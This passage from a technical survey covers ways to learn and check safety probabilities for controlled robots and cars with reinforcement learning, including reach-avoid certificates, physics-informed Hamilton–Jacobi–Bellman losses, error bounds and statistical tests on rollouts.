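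They also compared margins with ordinary summed rewards on a particle steering around obstacles. The margin method reached a higher success rate, and the summed method depended heavily on the size of the collision penalty. But the summed method used a discount factor of 0.95, compared with 0.9999 for the margin method, and its basic version let runs continue after a collision. The comparison therefore provides little evidence against a correctly written 0-or-1 reward.

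Later variants change the update or the task. Li, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Infinite Horizon Reach-Avoid Zero-Sum Games via Deep Reinforcement Learning*, designed a discounted value whose sign is exact at every discount factor under worst-case disturbances. *Formalizing the Relationship between Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gets a meaningful sign from a cost that accumulates over time. Sharpless, Hirsch and colleagues (2025), in *Dual-Objective reinforcement learning with Novel Hamilton-Jacobi-Bellman Formulations*, cover tasks with two targets and tasks in which the system must stay safe after reaching its target. They add the best reward and worst penalty so far to the state, because the right action can depend on whether the system has already reached a target.

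### Why the sign isn't a probability

With random dynamics, an average margin mixes how often the system fails with how badly it fails. Suppose one car stays at least a metre from a cliff edge in 90% of runs and goes a metre over it in the rest. Its worst margin averages at least 0.8 metres. Another car comes within 10 centimetres of the edge in every run but never goes over, so its average is at most 0.1 metres. The first car has the higher average even though it goes over the edge in 10% of its runs.

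Using the expected next value in the update doesn't even give the average worst margin. Suppose the current margin is 1 and the run ends at the next step, with a margin of either 3 or −1, each with probability 0.5. The expected next value is 1, so the undiscounted update returns min{1, 1} = 1. But the worst margin is 1 in the first case and −1 in the second, so its average is 0, and the system fails half the time.

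The problem disappears if the margin is 1 in safe states and 0 in failure states, because the average worst margin is then the probability of never failing. *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability in Reinforcement Learning* (Ganai, Gao and Herbert, 2024) describes the equivalent version for failure. With discounting, that version has the same update as the 2020 safety critics, and the same bias. The signal is also as sparse as before, because the margin no longer measures the distance to failure.

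### Reach-avoid probability certificates

Pan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Stochastic Minimum-Cost Reach-Avoid Reinforcement Learning*, combine a margin with an expectation and accept a lower bound on the probability instead of the probability itself. They call such a bound a reach-avoid probability certificate. Rescaled so that success counts as 1, their operator is

$$C(x) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{in the target set} \\ -1 & \text{in the failure set} \\ \max\{-m(x),\; \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[C(x')]\} & \text{elsewhere} \end{cases}$$

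Here *m* is a positive function that the designer chooses, such as one that grows with distance from the target. It sets a lower bound on the value of states from which failure is likely, so these values can reflect distance before the learner has reached the target. The update is a contraction for any γ below 1.

If *C*(*x*) is positive, the probability of reaching the target safely is at least *C*(*x*). To see why, note that the floor is negative, so it plays no part where *C* is positive, and there *C*(*x*) = γ E[*C*(*x′*)]. Replacing negative values on the right with 0 can only raise that side. Applying this repeatedly until the run ends leaves at most γ to the power *T* for each run that succeeds after *T* steps, and nothing for the others:

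$$C(x) \le \mathbb{E}\,[\,\gamma^T\,\mathbb{1}[\text{success}]\,] \le \mathbb{P}[\text{success}]$$

The middle term is the ordinary discounted delivery value from the previous section. It is also a lower bound on the true probability, and it is always at least as close to that probability as the certificate is. The certificate's advantage is therefore that it is easier to learn.

The next table shows the bounds for the steady delivery robot, with *m* = 0.1 at wobbling.

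| Discount factor | Certificate | Ordinary discounted value | True probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.299 | 0.398 | 0.667 |
| 0.999 | 0.429 | 0.625 | 0.667 |
| approaching 1 | 0.450 | 0.667 | 0.667 |

The gap remains even without discounting, because the certificate gives a wobbling robot −0.1 although its chance of delivery is 1/3. A monitor would have no positive bound for that state. In the paper's practical training algorithm, the target applies the floor to each sampled next state instead of to their average. This gives a tighter bound of 0.59 for the robot at γ = 0.999.

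Long tasks loosen the bound further. If success is certain but takes 1,000 steps, the certificate at γ = 0.999 is 0.37, and if it takes 5,000 steps, the certificate is 0.007. Pan and colleagues therefore train a second network to estimate the average of γ to the power *T* over successful runs, and divide the certificate by that estimate. They describe the result as uncertified. The corrected figure would still be a lower bound if the estimate were exact, because the middle term above equals the true average times the probability of success. But if the network underestimates the average, the corrected figure can exceed the true probability.

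Their experiments trained policies to reach a target at low cost, with a required success probability of 0.5. The two legged robots had 10% random noise in their actions, and the other three systems were deterministic. For four of the five systems, the next table compares how often policies reached the target when trained with the ordinary discounted value and when trained with the certificate. Both methods used the same number of training iterations and the same correction for arrival time.

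| Task | Ordinary discounted value | Certificate |
|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 43.9% | 79.9% |
| Hopper | 32.2% | 94.3% |
| Point robot | 45.3% | 78.2% |
| Fixed-wing aircraft | 47.1% | 87.6% |

The improvement is large, but it's unclear how much comes from the distance function. The certificate also counts failure as −1, whereas the ordinary value gives 0 both to failing and to never arriving. Pan and colleagues didn't test these two changes separately.

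On Hopper, the robot barely moved when the required probability was 0, because standing still had a low cost. Requirements from 0.1 to 0.7 gave high success rates at moderate cost, while higher ones raised the cost sharply for little gain.

These results show how good the policies are, not how accurate the estimates are. Pan and colleagues compared estimates with true probabilities only on FrozenLake, a small grid game, using the ordinary discounted value. Correcting for arrival time brought those estimates closer to the truth, as expected, because the correction is exact in theory for that value. The tightness of the certificate has not been tested on a robot.

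### Choosing a denser signal

Potential-based shaping is the best choice when the designer needs the probability itself. Margins suit systems with little randomness or bounded disturbances, where a yes-or-no answer is enough. Certificates are most useful for finding a policy that succeeds at all. The designer can then estimate that policy's safety probability separately, using the plain 0-or-1 reward.

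| Method | Where the signal is dense | Meaning of the output | Information required |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary shaping | wherever the designer adds a bonus | expected outcome plus bonuses | a bonus for useful behaviour |
| Potential-based shaping | wherever the potential changes | exact probability after adding Φ, if Φ is 0 at the end and all runs end | a rough guess of the probability in each state |
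| Safety margins | in every state | yes or no, from the sign | a signed distance to failure, and to the target for reach-avoid |
| Certificates | mainly in states where failure is likely | lower bound on the probability, if positive | target and failure sets, and a positive function outside the target |

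## Using a model of the dynamics as a training constraint

Potential-based shaping lets a designer supply a guess at the safety probability. A designer with a model of the system's dynamics can supply an equation that the safety probability must satisfy in every state, which is more reliable than a guess. Physics-informed reinforcement learning adds this equation to the training loss, so the network also learns from states that no run has visited.

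### The equation for the maximal safety probability

The equation is for states that change continuously, so the patrolling robot's state is now its sideways tilt *x*, which is 0 when the robot is upright. The robot falls when *x* reaches −1 or 1. Over a short time *dt*, the tilt changes by *f dt* plus a random amount with mean 0 and variance σ² *dt*. The drift *f* is the average rate of change, and σ is the strength of the noise. *V*(τ, *x*) is the probability that a robot with tilt *x* stays up for another τ seconds.

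After *dt* has passed, the remaining time is τ − *dt* and the tilt has changed by some amount Δ*x*. The chance of survival now is the average of the chances at the possible new tilts:

$$V(\tau, x) = \mathbb{E}\,[\,V(\tau - dt,\; x + \Delta x)\,]$$

This is the Bellman equation for survival with a very short time step. For small *dt*, the right-hand side is approximately

$$V - dt\,\frac{\partial V}{\partial \tau} + f\,dt\,\frac{\partial V}{\partial x} + \frac{1}{2}\sigma^2\,dt\,\frac{\partial^2 V}{\partial x^2}$$

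The random push averages to 0, but its square averages σ² *dt*, which is of the same order as the drift's contribution. The second derivative therefore stays in the equation, while higher derivatives drop out. Subtracting *V* and dividing by *dt* gives

$$-\frac{\partial V}{\partial \tau} + f\,\frac{\partial V}{\partial x} + \frac{1}{2}\sigma^2\,\frac{\partial^2 V}{\partial x^2} = 0$$

The first term is the gain from having less time left to survive. The second is the effect of the drift, which is negative if the robot is tipping towards a fall. The third is the effect of random pushes. Around the upright position, *V* is shaped like a hilltop, so a push in either direction lowers it and the term is negative. If *V* is the true probability, the three terms add up to zero.

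When a controller can choose an action *u*, the drift depends on *u*. Under the best action the terms still cancel, and under any worse action their sum is negative, because a mistake lowers the chance of survival on average. For several state variables, the maximal safety probability therefore satisfies

$$\max_u \left\{ -\frac{\partial V}{\partial \tau} + f(x,u)\cdot\nabla V + \frac{1}{2}\,\mathrm{tr}\left(\sigma\sigma^\top \nabla^2 V\right) \right\} = 0$$

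Here ∇*V* is the list of first derivatives, ∇²*V* is the matrix of second derivatives, and tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. This is a Hamilton–Jacobi–Bellman equation, the continuous-time form of the Bellman equation. Hoshino and Nakahira derived it for the maximal safety probability using existing theory on reach-avoid problems.

The equation has many solutions, including any constant, because all the derivatives of a constant are 0. The known values at the edges determine the right one. *V* is 0 at the failure boundary and 1 for every safe state when no time remains. For the tilting robot with no drift and σ = 0.5, these values and the equation give a one-second survival probability of 0.91 from upright and 0.68 from a tilt of 0.5. In a reach-avoid problem, *V* is 1 at the target, 0 at the failure boundary, and 0 for any state still undecided when time runs out.

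### Smoothing the boundary

The two boundary conditions conflict where they meet. When no time is left, a robot at a tilt of 1 should have a value of 0 because it has fallen, but a robot at a slightly smaller tilt should have a value of 1. No smooth function can have this jump, and a network's output must be smooth for its second derivatives to be meaningful.

Hoshino and Nakahira therefore replace the jump with a ramp. The final value is 1 for states at least ε inside the safe set and falls linearly to 0 at the boundary. With ε = 0.1, a robot that ends its run at a tilt of 0.95 counts as half a success. The resulting probability is slightly too low, but it approaches the true one as ε goes to 0. The ramp lowers the value by only about 0.003 for the upright robot with one second to go, but by much more for a robot near the edge with almost no time left.

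The time step causes another small mismatch. The equation describes a robot under continuous observation, but a simulator checks for a fall only at fixed steps. If the tilt passes 1 and comes back between two checks, the simulator records no fall. With 100 checks per second, the upright robot's survival probability in the data is about 0.92 instead of 0.91. The data and the equation agree only in the limit of short steps, which Hoshino and Nakahira state as an assumption.

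The other assumptions are that the drift and noise vary smoothly with the state, that the failure boundary is smooth, and that noise acts in every direction of the state space. The last assumption fails for many machines. A gust or bump changes a robot's speed directly, but changes its position only through the speed. Suppose the state includes the robot's tilt and the speed of that tilt, with noise acting only on the speed. A robot tilted almost to the failure boundary but swinging back upright has a good chance of survival, although the value at the boundary itself is 0. The true probability therefore jumps at the boundary, which a smooth network can only approximate.

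### The three losses

The 2024 algorithm is a deep Q-network with two extra terms in its loss:

$$L = L_{\text{data}} + \lambda\,L_{\text{equation}} + \mu\,L_{\text{boundary}}$$

The constants λ and μ weight the added terms. The network takes the state and the remaining time as input, which makes the survival probability an ordinary sum of rewards. Each update uses one batch of samples per loss.

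| Loss | Source of the samples | What training pushes towards |
|---|---|---|
| Data | stored transitions from the agent's runs | output equal to the reward plus the best estimate for the next state |
| Equation | states and remaining times drawn at random from the whole region | left-hand side of the equation equal to 0 |
| Boundary | half with no time left, half on the failure boundary | output equal to the ramp, or to 0 on the failure boundary |

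To compute the equation loss, the program picks the action with the highest current network output in each sampled state. It evaluates the drift and noise from the model, gets the derivatives of the network's output by automatic differentiation, and squares the left-hand side of the equation, which is called the residual. This step uses no simulation.

The residual is the temporal-difference error averaged over all possible next states and divided by the time step, in the limit as the step shrinks to 0. The equation loss therefore penalizes the same inconsistencies between neighbouring states as bootstrapping does, but it has no sampling noise and can be computed in any state the designer chooses.

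The equation loss also adjusts everything that contributes to the mismatch, whereas bootstrapping holds the target fixed and moves only the estimate. In the earlier two-state example of runaway growth, bootstrapping with a step size of 0.1 multiplied the parameter *w* by 1.1 at each update. Reducing the whole squared mismatch between *w* and 2*w* multiplies *w* by 0.9 instead, so it shrinks towards the correct value of 0. Ordinary reinforcement learning can't easily do this when transitions are random. With a single sampled next state, the squared mismatch also contains the randomness of that step, and minimising it biases the estimates. A model of the dynamics avoids this bias by supplying the average over possible next states.

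If the model is correct, the equation and the edge values completely determine the answer. The data add no information about it, but they help the training program find it.

### The first experiments

The 2024 test system has two variables, with drifts of −*x*₁³ − *x*₂ and *x*₁ + *x*₂ + *u*, and noise of strength 0.2 on each. It fails when *x*₂ reaches −1 or 1. The controller chooses *u* from five values between −1 and 1, and the horizon is 2.0. Hoshino and Nakahira trained three methods eight times each: plain deep Q-learning, deep Q-learning with the boundary loss only (λ = 0), and the full method with λ = 0.01 and μ = 1.

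The full method found a safe policy where plain deep Q-learning often failed to, and its average reward rose in fewer episodes, especially early in training. But not all of this improvement comes from the equation. The boundary loss gives the network known 0s and 1s in every batch, which removes much of the sparse-reward problem without any model of the dynamics.

They also compared the full method with training on a shaped reward that added 0.05(1 − *x*₂²) at each step, a bonus for staying near the centre. Early in training, the full method needed about as few episodes as training with the shaped reward. The full method's output still estimates the safety probability, whereas the bonus distorts the value because it isn't a change in potential.

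The accuracy test used the boundary-only version as its baseline, so it isolates the equation's effect better. The researchers cut the training runs to 1.5 and then 1.0 time units, but still estimated the probability of surviving for 2.0. Shorter runs contain fewer failures, which matters if failures are harmful. Shortening the runs made the estimates worse with the boundary loss alone, but with the equation added, they stayed close to simulated probabilities at 100 test states. The 1.0-unit runs gave no data for remaining times between 1.0 and 2.0, so the equation extended the values from shorter horizons.

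Training became unstable when the weight on the equation loss, λ, was too large, and λ had to be reduced to 0.005 for runs of 1.5 and 0.003 for runs of 1.0. The paper attributes this instability to relying too much on the action the network currently prefers. Early in training that action is often wrong, and a heavily weighted equation loss then forces the whole region to agree with a bad policy.

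Needing fewer failures for training is useful mainly when the data come from real hardware and the model is good enough to trust beyond those data. Otherwise, anyone who can write down the drift and noise can also simulate them, and simulated failures do no harm. The problem also has only two variables, so dynamic programming on a grid would have solved it directly.

### Drifting a simulated car

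Hoshino and colleagues then applied the method to CARLA, a driving simulator with more detailed physics than their equation. The network's input was the remaining time and 15 numbers describing the car and the road ahead. The equation came from a bicycle model, which treats each pair of wheels as one, and the researchers assumed they knew the model's parameters.

In the lane-keeping task described earlier, ten training runs settled at similar average rewards after about 20,000 episodes. The learned probability was near 1 in the middle of the lane and fell towards the edges, at large heading angles and at higher speeds, as it should. A monitor would also need the probabilities themselves to be accurate, but different trained agents gave different values, and the researchers wrote that the accuracy needed further investigation.

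In the second task, the car started in a corner of a racing circuit, travelling at 30 metres per second and already sliding. Success meant staying within 8 metres of the centre line. At a learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁵, six of eight training runs collapsed to zero reward. A rate of 5 × 10⁻⁵ gave the highest rewards, but a few of those runs also collapsed, and the researchers left them out of the plotted curve.

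They chose the agent that behaved best in simulation and ran it from 20 starting conditions. It had learned only from rewards of 0 and 1, and it drifted through the corner every time without hitting the edge of the track. This is a good result for a controller, but 20 successes out of 20 are consistent with a success probability of 0.86. Choosing the best agent by its test behaviour also inflates the result.

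The study gives little evidence for the equation itself. The researchers did not compare their method with a plain deep Q-network, and they dropped the noise term and the terms for the road ahead from the equation. Without noise, the equation requires *V* to stay constant along the car's path until the run ends, where its value is 0 or 1, apart from the ramp. Any probability in between violates the equation. In the lane-keeping task, the equation had a weight of only 10⁻⁴, so the data probably outweighed it.

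### Small losses, wrong answer

In August 2026 the same group's *Physics-informed Reinforcement Learning for Stochastic Reach-Avoid Analysis* was more critical of equation-based training. It explains that a reach-avoid problem has no rewards in the interior, so all information about the value has to travel inward from the boundary. Training on the equation alone can therefore produce a solution that is close to 0 almost everywhere. This is the sparse-reward problem again, but across the state space instead of over time.

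The paper argues that the discount factor γ can be 1 because each run earns at most one reward of 1, which keeps values between 0 and 1. The clock ensures the right answer, which bounded values alone would not. The paper also warns that taking the highest estimated value across actions inflates noisy estimates. It replaces the deep Q-network with TD3, an algorithm with one network for choosing actions and two critics, and bootstraps from the lower of the critics' two estimates.

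The main change is a schedule for the loss weights. Each weight moves from an initial to a final value along an S-shaped curve:

$$w(k) = w_{\text{start}} + \frac{w_{\text{end}} - w_{\text{start}}}{1 + e^{-\alpha(k-c)}}$$

where *k* counts updates, *c* is the midpoint of the change and α sets how sharp it is. Training starts with the data loss alone. In the first experiment, the data loss then gives way completely to the equation and boundary losses. With *c* = 50,000 and α = 10⁻⁴, its weight is half the original at 50,000 updates and below 1% at 100,000.

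That experiment has a known answer. A number *x* moves at a speed between −1 and 1, with noise of strength 1, and must reach 2 within two time units. The best policy is to always move up at full speed. Starting from *x* = 0, this succeeds with probability 0.63, while always moving down succeeds with probability about 0.01.

The experiment compared three methods, each run with ten random seeds. TD3 by itself learned the task in all ten runs. A method that relied on the equation and boundary losses, alternating between evaluating the policy and improving it, failed in six runs, but in the other four its probabilities were more accurate than TD3's. The scheduled method succeeded in all ten runs and was about as accurate as those four.

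The failed runs would have been hard to spot from their training losses. Their equation losses were no larger than those of the successful runs, and their boundary losses fell to similar levels. Only the temporal-difference loss on simulated trajectories distinguished them. A designer who trains on an equation should therefore also compute this loss, even if it isn't used in training.

Researchers have seen the same failure in physics-informed networks for other equations. *Curriculum Learning of Physics-Informed Neural Networks based on Spatial Correlation* (2026) describes three forms of it, which it credits to Penwarden and colleagues: the interior collapses to near zero, boundary information never reaches the interior, or that information is distorted when it does. *ProPINN* (2025) describes networks that closely satisfy the equation in the interior but stay far from the true solution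 there.

Andersen and Matsubara (2026), in *PINNs Failure Modes are Overfitting*, attribute the failures to overfitting. They plotted the residual and found that it was small at the training points but not between them, and that regularisation, which discourages needlessly complicated functions, removed the failures. Overfitting may not explain the six failed runs, because the August 2026 experiment drew 1,000 new interior points at every update, so the network had no fixed set of points to memorise.

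Learning a policy is harder than only solving the equation, because the best action depends on the slope of *V* rather than its value. *Physics-Informed Policy Iteration for High-Dimensional Hamilton--Jacobi--Bellman Equations* (2025) points out that a small error in the value, or a small residual, can therefore produce a poor controller. Where *V* is nearly flat and close to 0, a tiny error can reverse the sign of the estimated slope and send the system the wrong way.

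### The larger drifting experiment

The second experiment in the August 2026 paper was again about drifting, and the state had seven variables plus the remaining time. The car had to reach a small set of states around a steady drift without spinning, leaving the road or losing speed. This time the simulator used the same kind of bicycle model as the equation, with noise, so the experiment doesn't test what happens when the model is wrong.

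TD3 learned little when runs started anywhere in the state space, because most of them ended without reaching the target. Runs instead started close to the steady drift for the first million updates, then from a widening range of states until 5 million updates. The equation was added to training only after that. The physics-informed loss did not replace the exploration methods described earlier, because it needed a reasonable policy to start from.

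Increasing the equation's weight too fast damaged the policy and sometimes drove the critic towards 0, so the data loss kept its full weight throughout. At first, the equation samples came mainly from states the car had visited, and later they covered the rest of the region as well. Starting every run with the full time remaining had worked best for TD3 alone, but it made the critic collapse once the equation's weight grew. With those starts, the data covered only some combinations of state and remaining time, while the equation applied to all of them. The problem went away when runs started with a random amount of time remaining.

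Tuning required so many decisions that the researchers delegated it to OpenAI's Codex, an AI coding agent. After each round, Codex read a summary of the finished runs and proposed new weights for the next million updates.

The table gives the mean squared difference between the learned probability and the success rate in simulation, for each trained policy.

| Training | Updates | Mean squared error |
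|---|---|---|
| TD3, full time at the start | 5 million | 0.0657 |
| TD3, random time at the start | not stated | 0.0636 |
| Scheduled method, first stage | 10 million | 0.0617 |
| Scheduled method, second stage | 15 million | 0.0586 |

After further training, the error was 11% lower than that of the original TD3 network. The improvement came in states far from those TD3 had visited, while TD3 alone was more accurate near the visited states. Some of the improvement may also come from training three times as long, or from selection, because the coding agent was instructed to reduce the gap between predicted and simulated probabilities.

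A mean squared error of 0.0586 corresponds to a typical error of about 0.24. This is too large for a monitor with a threshold of 0.99, and even a monitor with a threshold of 0.6 would often be wrong. The learned function still has a sensible shape, with high values around the steady drift. It also correctly gave a low value to a starting state from which the car looked recoverable in one two-variable view but left the road in another.

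### Fixed controllers and error bounds

For a fixed controller, the equation has no maximum over actions, so it is linear and much easier to analyse. *A Generalizable Physics-informed Learning Framework for Risk Probability Estimation* (Wang and Nakahira, 2023) trains networks on this version, and *Generalizable Physics-Informed Learning for Stochastic Safety-Critical Systems* (Wang, Chern and Nakahira, 2024) develops it further. They derive equations for four related quantities: the smallest safety margin during a run, the time of the first failure, how close an unsafe system comes to safety, and how long it takes to recover. The networks learn from simulated success rates instead of bootstrapped targets.

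In the main test, a number drifts towards a safe region at speed 1 with noise of strength 1. The network was trained on success rates only for starting points far from the region and horizons up to 8, and then predicted the rest, including horizons up to 10. The average error was 0.092 for a fitted spline (a smooth curve through the data), 0.015 for a plain network and 0.003 for a network trained with the equation. The equation helped even more with the slope of the probability, which a controller needs to steer towards safety. The network trained with the equation had an average slope error of 0.0006, while calculating the slope directly from simulated success rates gave an error of 0.0278.

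The network also took the drift speed as an input. After training on four speeds between 0.1 and 1, it predicted probabilities for other speeds up to 2 with an average error of 0.007. A single network could therefore work for a robot whose load changes, as long as the equation remains correct for each load.

How large can the error be if the network satisfies the equation only approximately? For a fixed policy, consider how the network's output changes along a run. It changes on average by the residual times the elapsed time, while the true probability doesn't change on average. At the end of the run, the two differ only by the network's error on the boundary. So, for a remaining time τ,

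$$|\text{error}| \;\le\; \text{largest boundary error} + \tau \times \text{largest residual}$$

This is the continuous counterpart of Hansen's bound for shortest-path problems.

Wang and colleagues prove a similar bound, but theirs multiplies the residual term by a constant *C* and divides it by σ², so the bound weakens as the noise shrinks. For their own test system, with drift 1, noise 1 and a region 12 units wide, the formula for *C* in their proof gives about 4 × 10¹⁵. The simpler bound has neither factor.

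Both bounds depend on the largest residual anywhere, but training measures only the average residual at sampled points. Wang and colleagues derive an upper limit on the largest residual from the average by assuming that the residual can change only so steeply. With *d* state variables, this upper limit shrinks only in proportion to the average residual raised to the power 1/(*d* + 2). For the seven-variable car, making the limit ten times smaller could require an average residual a billion times smaller. A network can therefore have a small loss and still be badly wrong, as in the six failed runs.

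The bound also concerns the policy that the network evaluates. If that policy is poor, a network with a tiny residual accurately estimates a low probability, and the maximal safety probability may be much higher. The August 2026 paper proves that in this case the estimate can exceed the maximal probability by at most the bound, but the estimate can still be far too low.

*Verifiable Error Bounds for Physics-Informed Neural Network Solutions of Lyapunov and Hamilton-Jacobi-Bellman* (Liu, 2026) notes that most work on such networks doesn't guarantee that a small residual means a small error. Liu has a program verify a limit on the residual over a whole region, and uses it to derive certified limits on the value. The results are for stability and control costs, so they don't apply directly to safety probabilities, but the bound above could use a verified limit on the residual in the same way.

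Wang and colleagues also tested their method on a pendulum balanced on a cart, and report that its predictions closely matched simulation. The training and test points covered the same region, so this was easier than predicting beyond the data. The noise acted only on the velocities, which breaks the assumption behind their error bound. They show the comparison in plots but give no overall error value.

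### Which systems have a usable equation

Fontanari and colleagues object that equation-based methods need an explicit, differentiable model, which rules out black-box simulators and legged robots. This is partly too strong, because the algorithms above differentiate the network but only evaluate the drift and noise. They would still run if the drift or noise were not differentiable at a few points. Smooth dynamics matter for the proofs that a smooth solution exists.

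Contact is a more serious obstacle because a foot's velocity changes almost instantly when it hits the floor, and an ordinary drift term cannot describe that. This happens at every step the two-legged delivery robot takes, so the tilt equation is at best a rough summary of its behaviour. In principle, a designer could require the safety probability to be the same just before and just after an impact. None of these experiments includes an impact, so it is unknown whether a network would train well under that condition.

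Second derivatives add a lot of computation to training. A system with eight variables has 36 different second derivatives, although independent noise on each variable reduces the number needed to eight. The program has to compute them at every sampled point and then differentiate the result again to update the network. *Neural Spline Operators for Risk Quantification in Stochastic Systems* (Wang, Romagnoli and colleagues, 2025) avoids this by having the network output the coefficients of splines, whose derivatives have exact formulas. Setting some coefficients directly also makes the boundary values exact, so training needs no boundary loss. But the coefficients form a grid over all the variables and time, so their number grows exponentially with the number of variables, which neural networks were supposed to avoid. With ten per dimension, seven variables and time would need 100 million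 coefficients.

If a black-box simulator can start in any state, the program can use it to approximate the residual without derivatives or a formula for the drift. The program simulates many single short steps from a chosen state, averages the network's estimates at the resulting states, and compares that average with its estimate at the chosen state. This also works when the motion includes impacts, but it requires more simulation, and noise in the average matters more as the time step shrinks.

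If the problem has at most four or five variables and the model is trusted, a grid solution is usually better because its errors are easier to control. With more variables, the evidence supports using the equation late in training, at a low weight, to improve a critic that ordinary reinforcement learning has already made roughly right.

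## Checking a learned safety probability

Six of the physics-informed runs had small training losses but wrong probabilities, so a designer has to check the learned probabilities directly. Some checks need only the network, while others need thousands of simulated runs. It makes sense to start with the network-only checks, because they take little compute and catch most coding mistakes.

### Checks that need no simulation

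Every output should lie between 0 and 1. If the program clips outputs to this range, it should log the values before clipping, since a value such as 1.3 is an early sign of runaway growth. The output should be 0 in failure states and 1 in target states. For a survival probability, it should be 1 in every safe state when no time remains.

The survival probability can't rise as the remaining time grows, because surviving 100 steps requires surviving the first ten. If a network's estimates do rise, the program may be giving it the time elapsed instead of the time remaining. The chance of making a delivery before a deadline, however, should rise with the time available.

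If every run ends, a second network trained to estimate the probability of failure should output 1 minus the first network's output. If the two outputs add up to less than 1, the likely cause is a discount factor or runs that never end. The outputs can also add up to 1 by accident. Suppose the delivery robot's policy is to wait forever in the state "steady". Each network's Bellman equation then sets the value of "steady" equal to itself, which is true of any value. If both outputs start at 0.5, they stay there and add up to 1, although the robot never delivers or falls.

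Training the same network twice, once with outputs that start near 0 and once with outputs that start near 1, exposes this problem. If the results differ, either the data don't determine the answer or training stopped too early.

Networks trained with different random seeds should also agree. Tabbara, Yang and Sibai (2025), in *Statistically Assuring Safety of Control Systems using Ensembles of Safety Filters*, trained five safety filters that differed only in their seed, for a simulated car that had to overtake another car and avoid oncoming traffic. In 50 test drives each, the best filter allowed one violation and the worst allowed 11, compared with 23 without a filter. Agreement between seeds is weaker evidence of accuracy than disagreement is of error, because networks trained on the same data can share the same error.

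### Why a low Bellman error proves little

A learned safety probability can be wrong even when its Bellman error is 0. The Bellman error here is the gap between an estimate and the average of its training target, and it is convenient because computing it takes only stored transitions. But for perpetual safety, an estimate of 0 in every state has a Bellman error of 0, even if the true probability is 1.

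Even with a target set, an estimate can have a small Bellman error and still be far from the true probabilities. In the earlier corridor of 76 squares, every run succeeds, so an estimate of 0 everywhere is wrong by 1 at every square. But its Bellman error is 1 at the last square and 0 at the other 75, which gives a mean squared Bellman error of only 0.013. If the data don't include the final step, the measured Bellman error is 0.

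*Why Should I Trust You, Bellman?* (Fujimoto, Meger and colleagues, 2022) shows that Bellman errors can be small even when value errors are large. The Bellman error in a state equals the value error there minus γ times the average value error in the next state, so value errors in the same direction cancel. If the original delivery robot's estimates are 0.8 for steady and 0.4 for wobbling, the estimate for steady is 0.133 too high, but the Bellman errors are only 0.002 and 0. At γ = 0.99, an average Bellman error of 1 is compatible with an average value error from about 0.5 to 100. Without a discount, the upper limit is the expected length of a run instead of 100.

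They also compared training methods on five simulated robots. On the humanoid, with the noisiest data, minimising the Bellman error directly gave a mean squared Bellman error of 0.07 and a value error of 63% of the average true value. Fitted Q-evaluation, which trains towards fixed targets much as PVF does, gave a far larger mean squared Bellman error, 484, but a much smaller value error, 10%. The robots were deterministic, so sampling noise doesn't explain the result.

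The Bellman error can still help track one method's accuracy on data from the policy that the method evaluates, where Fujimoto and colleagues found that it correlates strongly with value error. It can't show which of two methods is more accurate.

### Reference rollouts and the Wilson interval

A reference rollout is a fresh simulated run that the program uses only for checking. The designer picks a state, runs the policy from it *n* times and compares the success rate $\hat p$ with the network's estimate. The Wilson interval gives the range of true probabilities that are compatible with that rate:

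$$\frac{\hat p + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \;\pm\; z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}}$$

Here *z* is 1.96 for 95% confidence and 2.81 for 99.5%. The interval contains every *p* within *z* standard errors of $\hat p$, where the standard error is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*).

The simpler textbook interval uses $\hat p$ in place of *p* in the standard error, so its width is zero after a set of runs with no failures, as if the success probability were certainly 1. Brown, Cai and DasGupta (2001), in *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion*, found that this interval's actual coverage is erratic even in cases that textbooks describe as safe, and recommend Wilson's interval for small samples.

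Fontanari and colleagues used 4,000 rollouts per state, a threshold of 0.99 and 99.5% confidence. At *p* = 0.99 the standard error is 0.00157, so the confidence interval extends 2.81 standard errors, or 0.0044, on each side of the observed success rate. The whole interval is therefore at or above 0.99 if the observed rate is at least 0.9944, and below 0.99 if the observed rate is below 0.9856.

| Successes in 4,000 | Failures | Verdict at a threshold of 0.99 |
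|---|---|---|
| 3,978 or more | 22 or fewer | at least 0.99 |
| 3,943 to 3,977 | 23 to 57 | unclear |
| 3,942 or fewer | 58 or more | below 0.99 |

A state can be safe enough and still get an unclear result. If its true safety probability is 0.995, it passes about 72% of such tests. In PVF's experiments, less than 4.5% of the states were unclear, and the researchers excluded them from the accuracy scores. Excluding them is reasonable, but it removes the states close to the threshold, where a monitor is most likely to be wrong.

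The number of rollouts should be fixed in advance. If a program keeps adding runs until the interval clears the threshold, each check is another chance to pass by luck, so the real confidence is lower than the stated one. Checking many states causes a similar problem, because at 99.5% confidence about five intervals in 1,000 will miss the true probability.

### Runs without a failure

No finite number of successful runs can prove that a safety probability is 1. For example, a robot that fails on average once in 100,000 runs has a 96% chance of completing 4,000 runs without a failure.

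Observing no failures in *n* runs puts an upper limit on the failure probability *p*. The chance of *n* runs without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this to 0.05 and solving for *p* gives about 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.0. So after 4,000 runs without a failure, the failure probability is at most 0.00075 with 95% confidence.

At 99.5% confidence, the Wilson interval after the same 4,000 runs has a lower bound of 0.998. PVF's test therefore could not have certified any state at 0.999, however safe. That would take at least 7,900 runs without a failure.

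### Calibration

Running thousands of rollouts from one state gives a precise estimate of its safety probability, while a calibration test checks the network's outputs across many states. A network is calibrated if 70% of runs succeed from the states to which it gives a probability of 0.7, and likewise for every other output. To test this, a program groups states by the network's output and compares the average output in each group with the fraction of runs that succeeded.

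All states in a run share one outcome, so 100 runs of the delivery robot contain about 6,700 states but only 100 independent results. Using one state per run makes the results independent, but the program should choose the step number before the run starts. If it instead picks a random step from each finished run, it too often picks wobbles that end in a fall, because those runs are shorter. A wobbling robot would then seem to succeed 14% of the time instead of 33%.

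Unfinished runs cause a further bias. *Arrive and Survive* (2026), which studies how to reach goals when failure ends the run, counts a run with no failure before the time limit as having survived, and lists this as a limitation.

Calibration alone doesn't make a network useful. Francis-Meretzki, Mutti and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Difference Calibration in Sequential Tasks*, split the Brier score, the mean squared difference between prediction and outcome, into two parts:

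$$\mathbb{E}[(F-Y)^2] = \mathbb{E}[(F-\eta)^2] + \mathbb{E}[\eta(1-\eta)]$$

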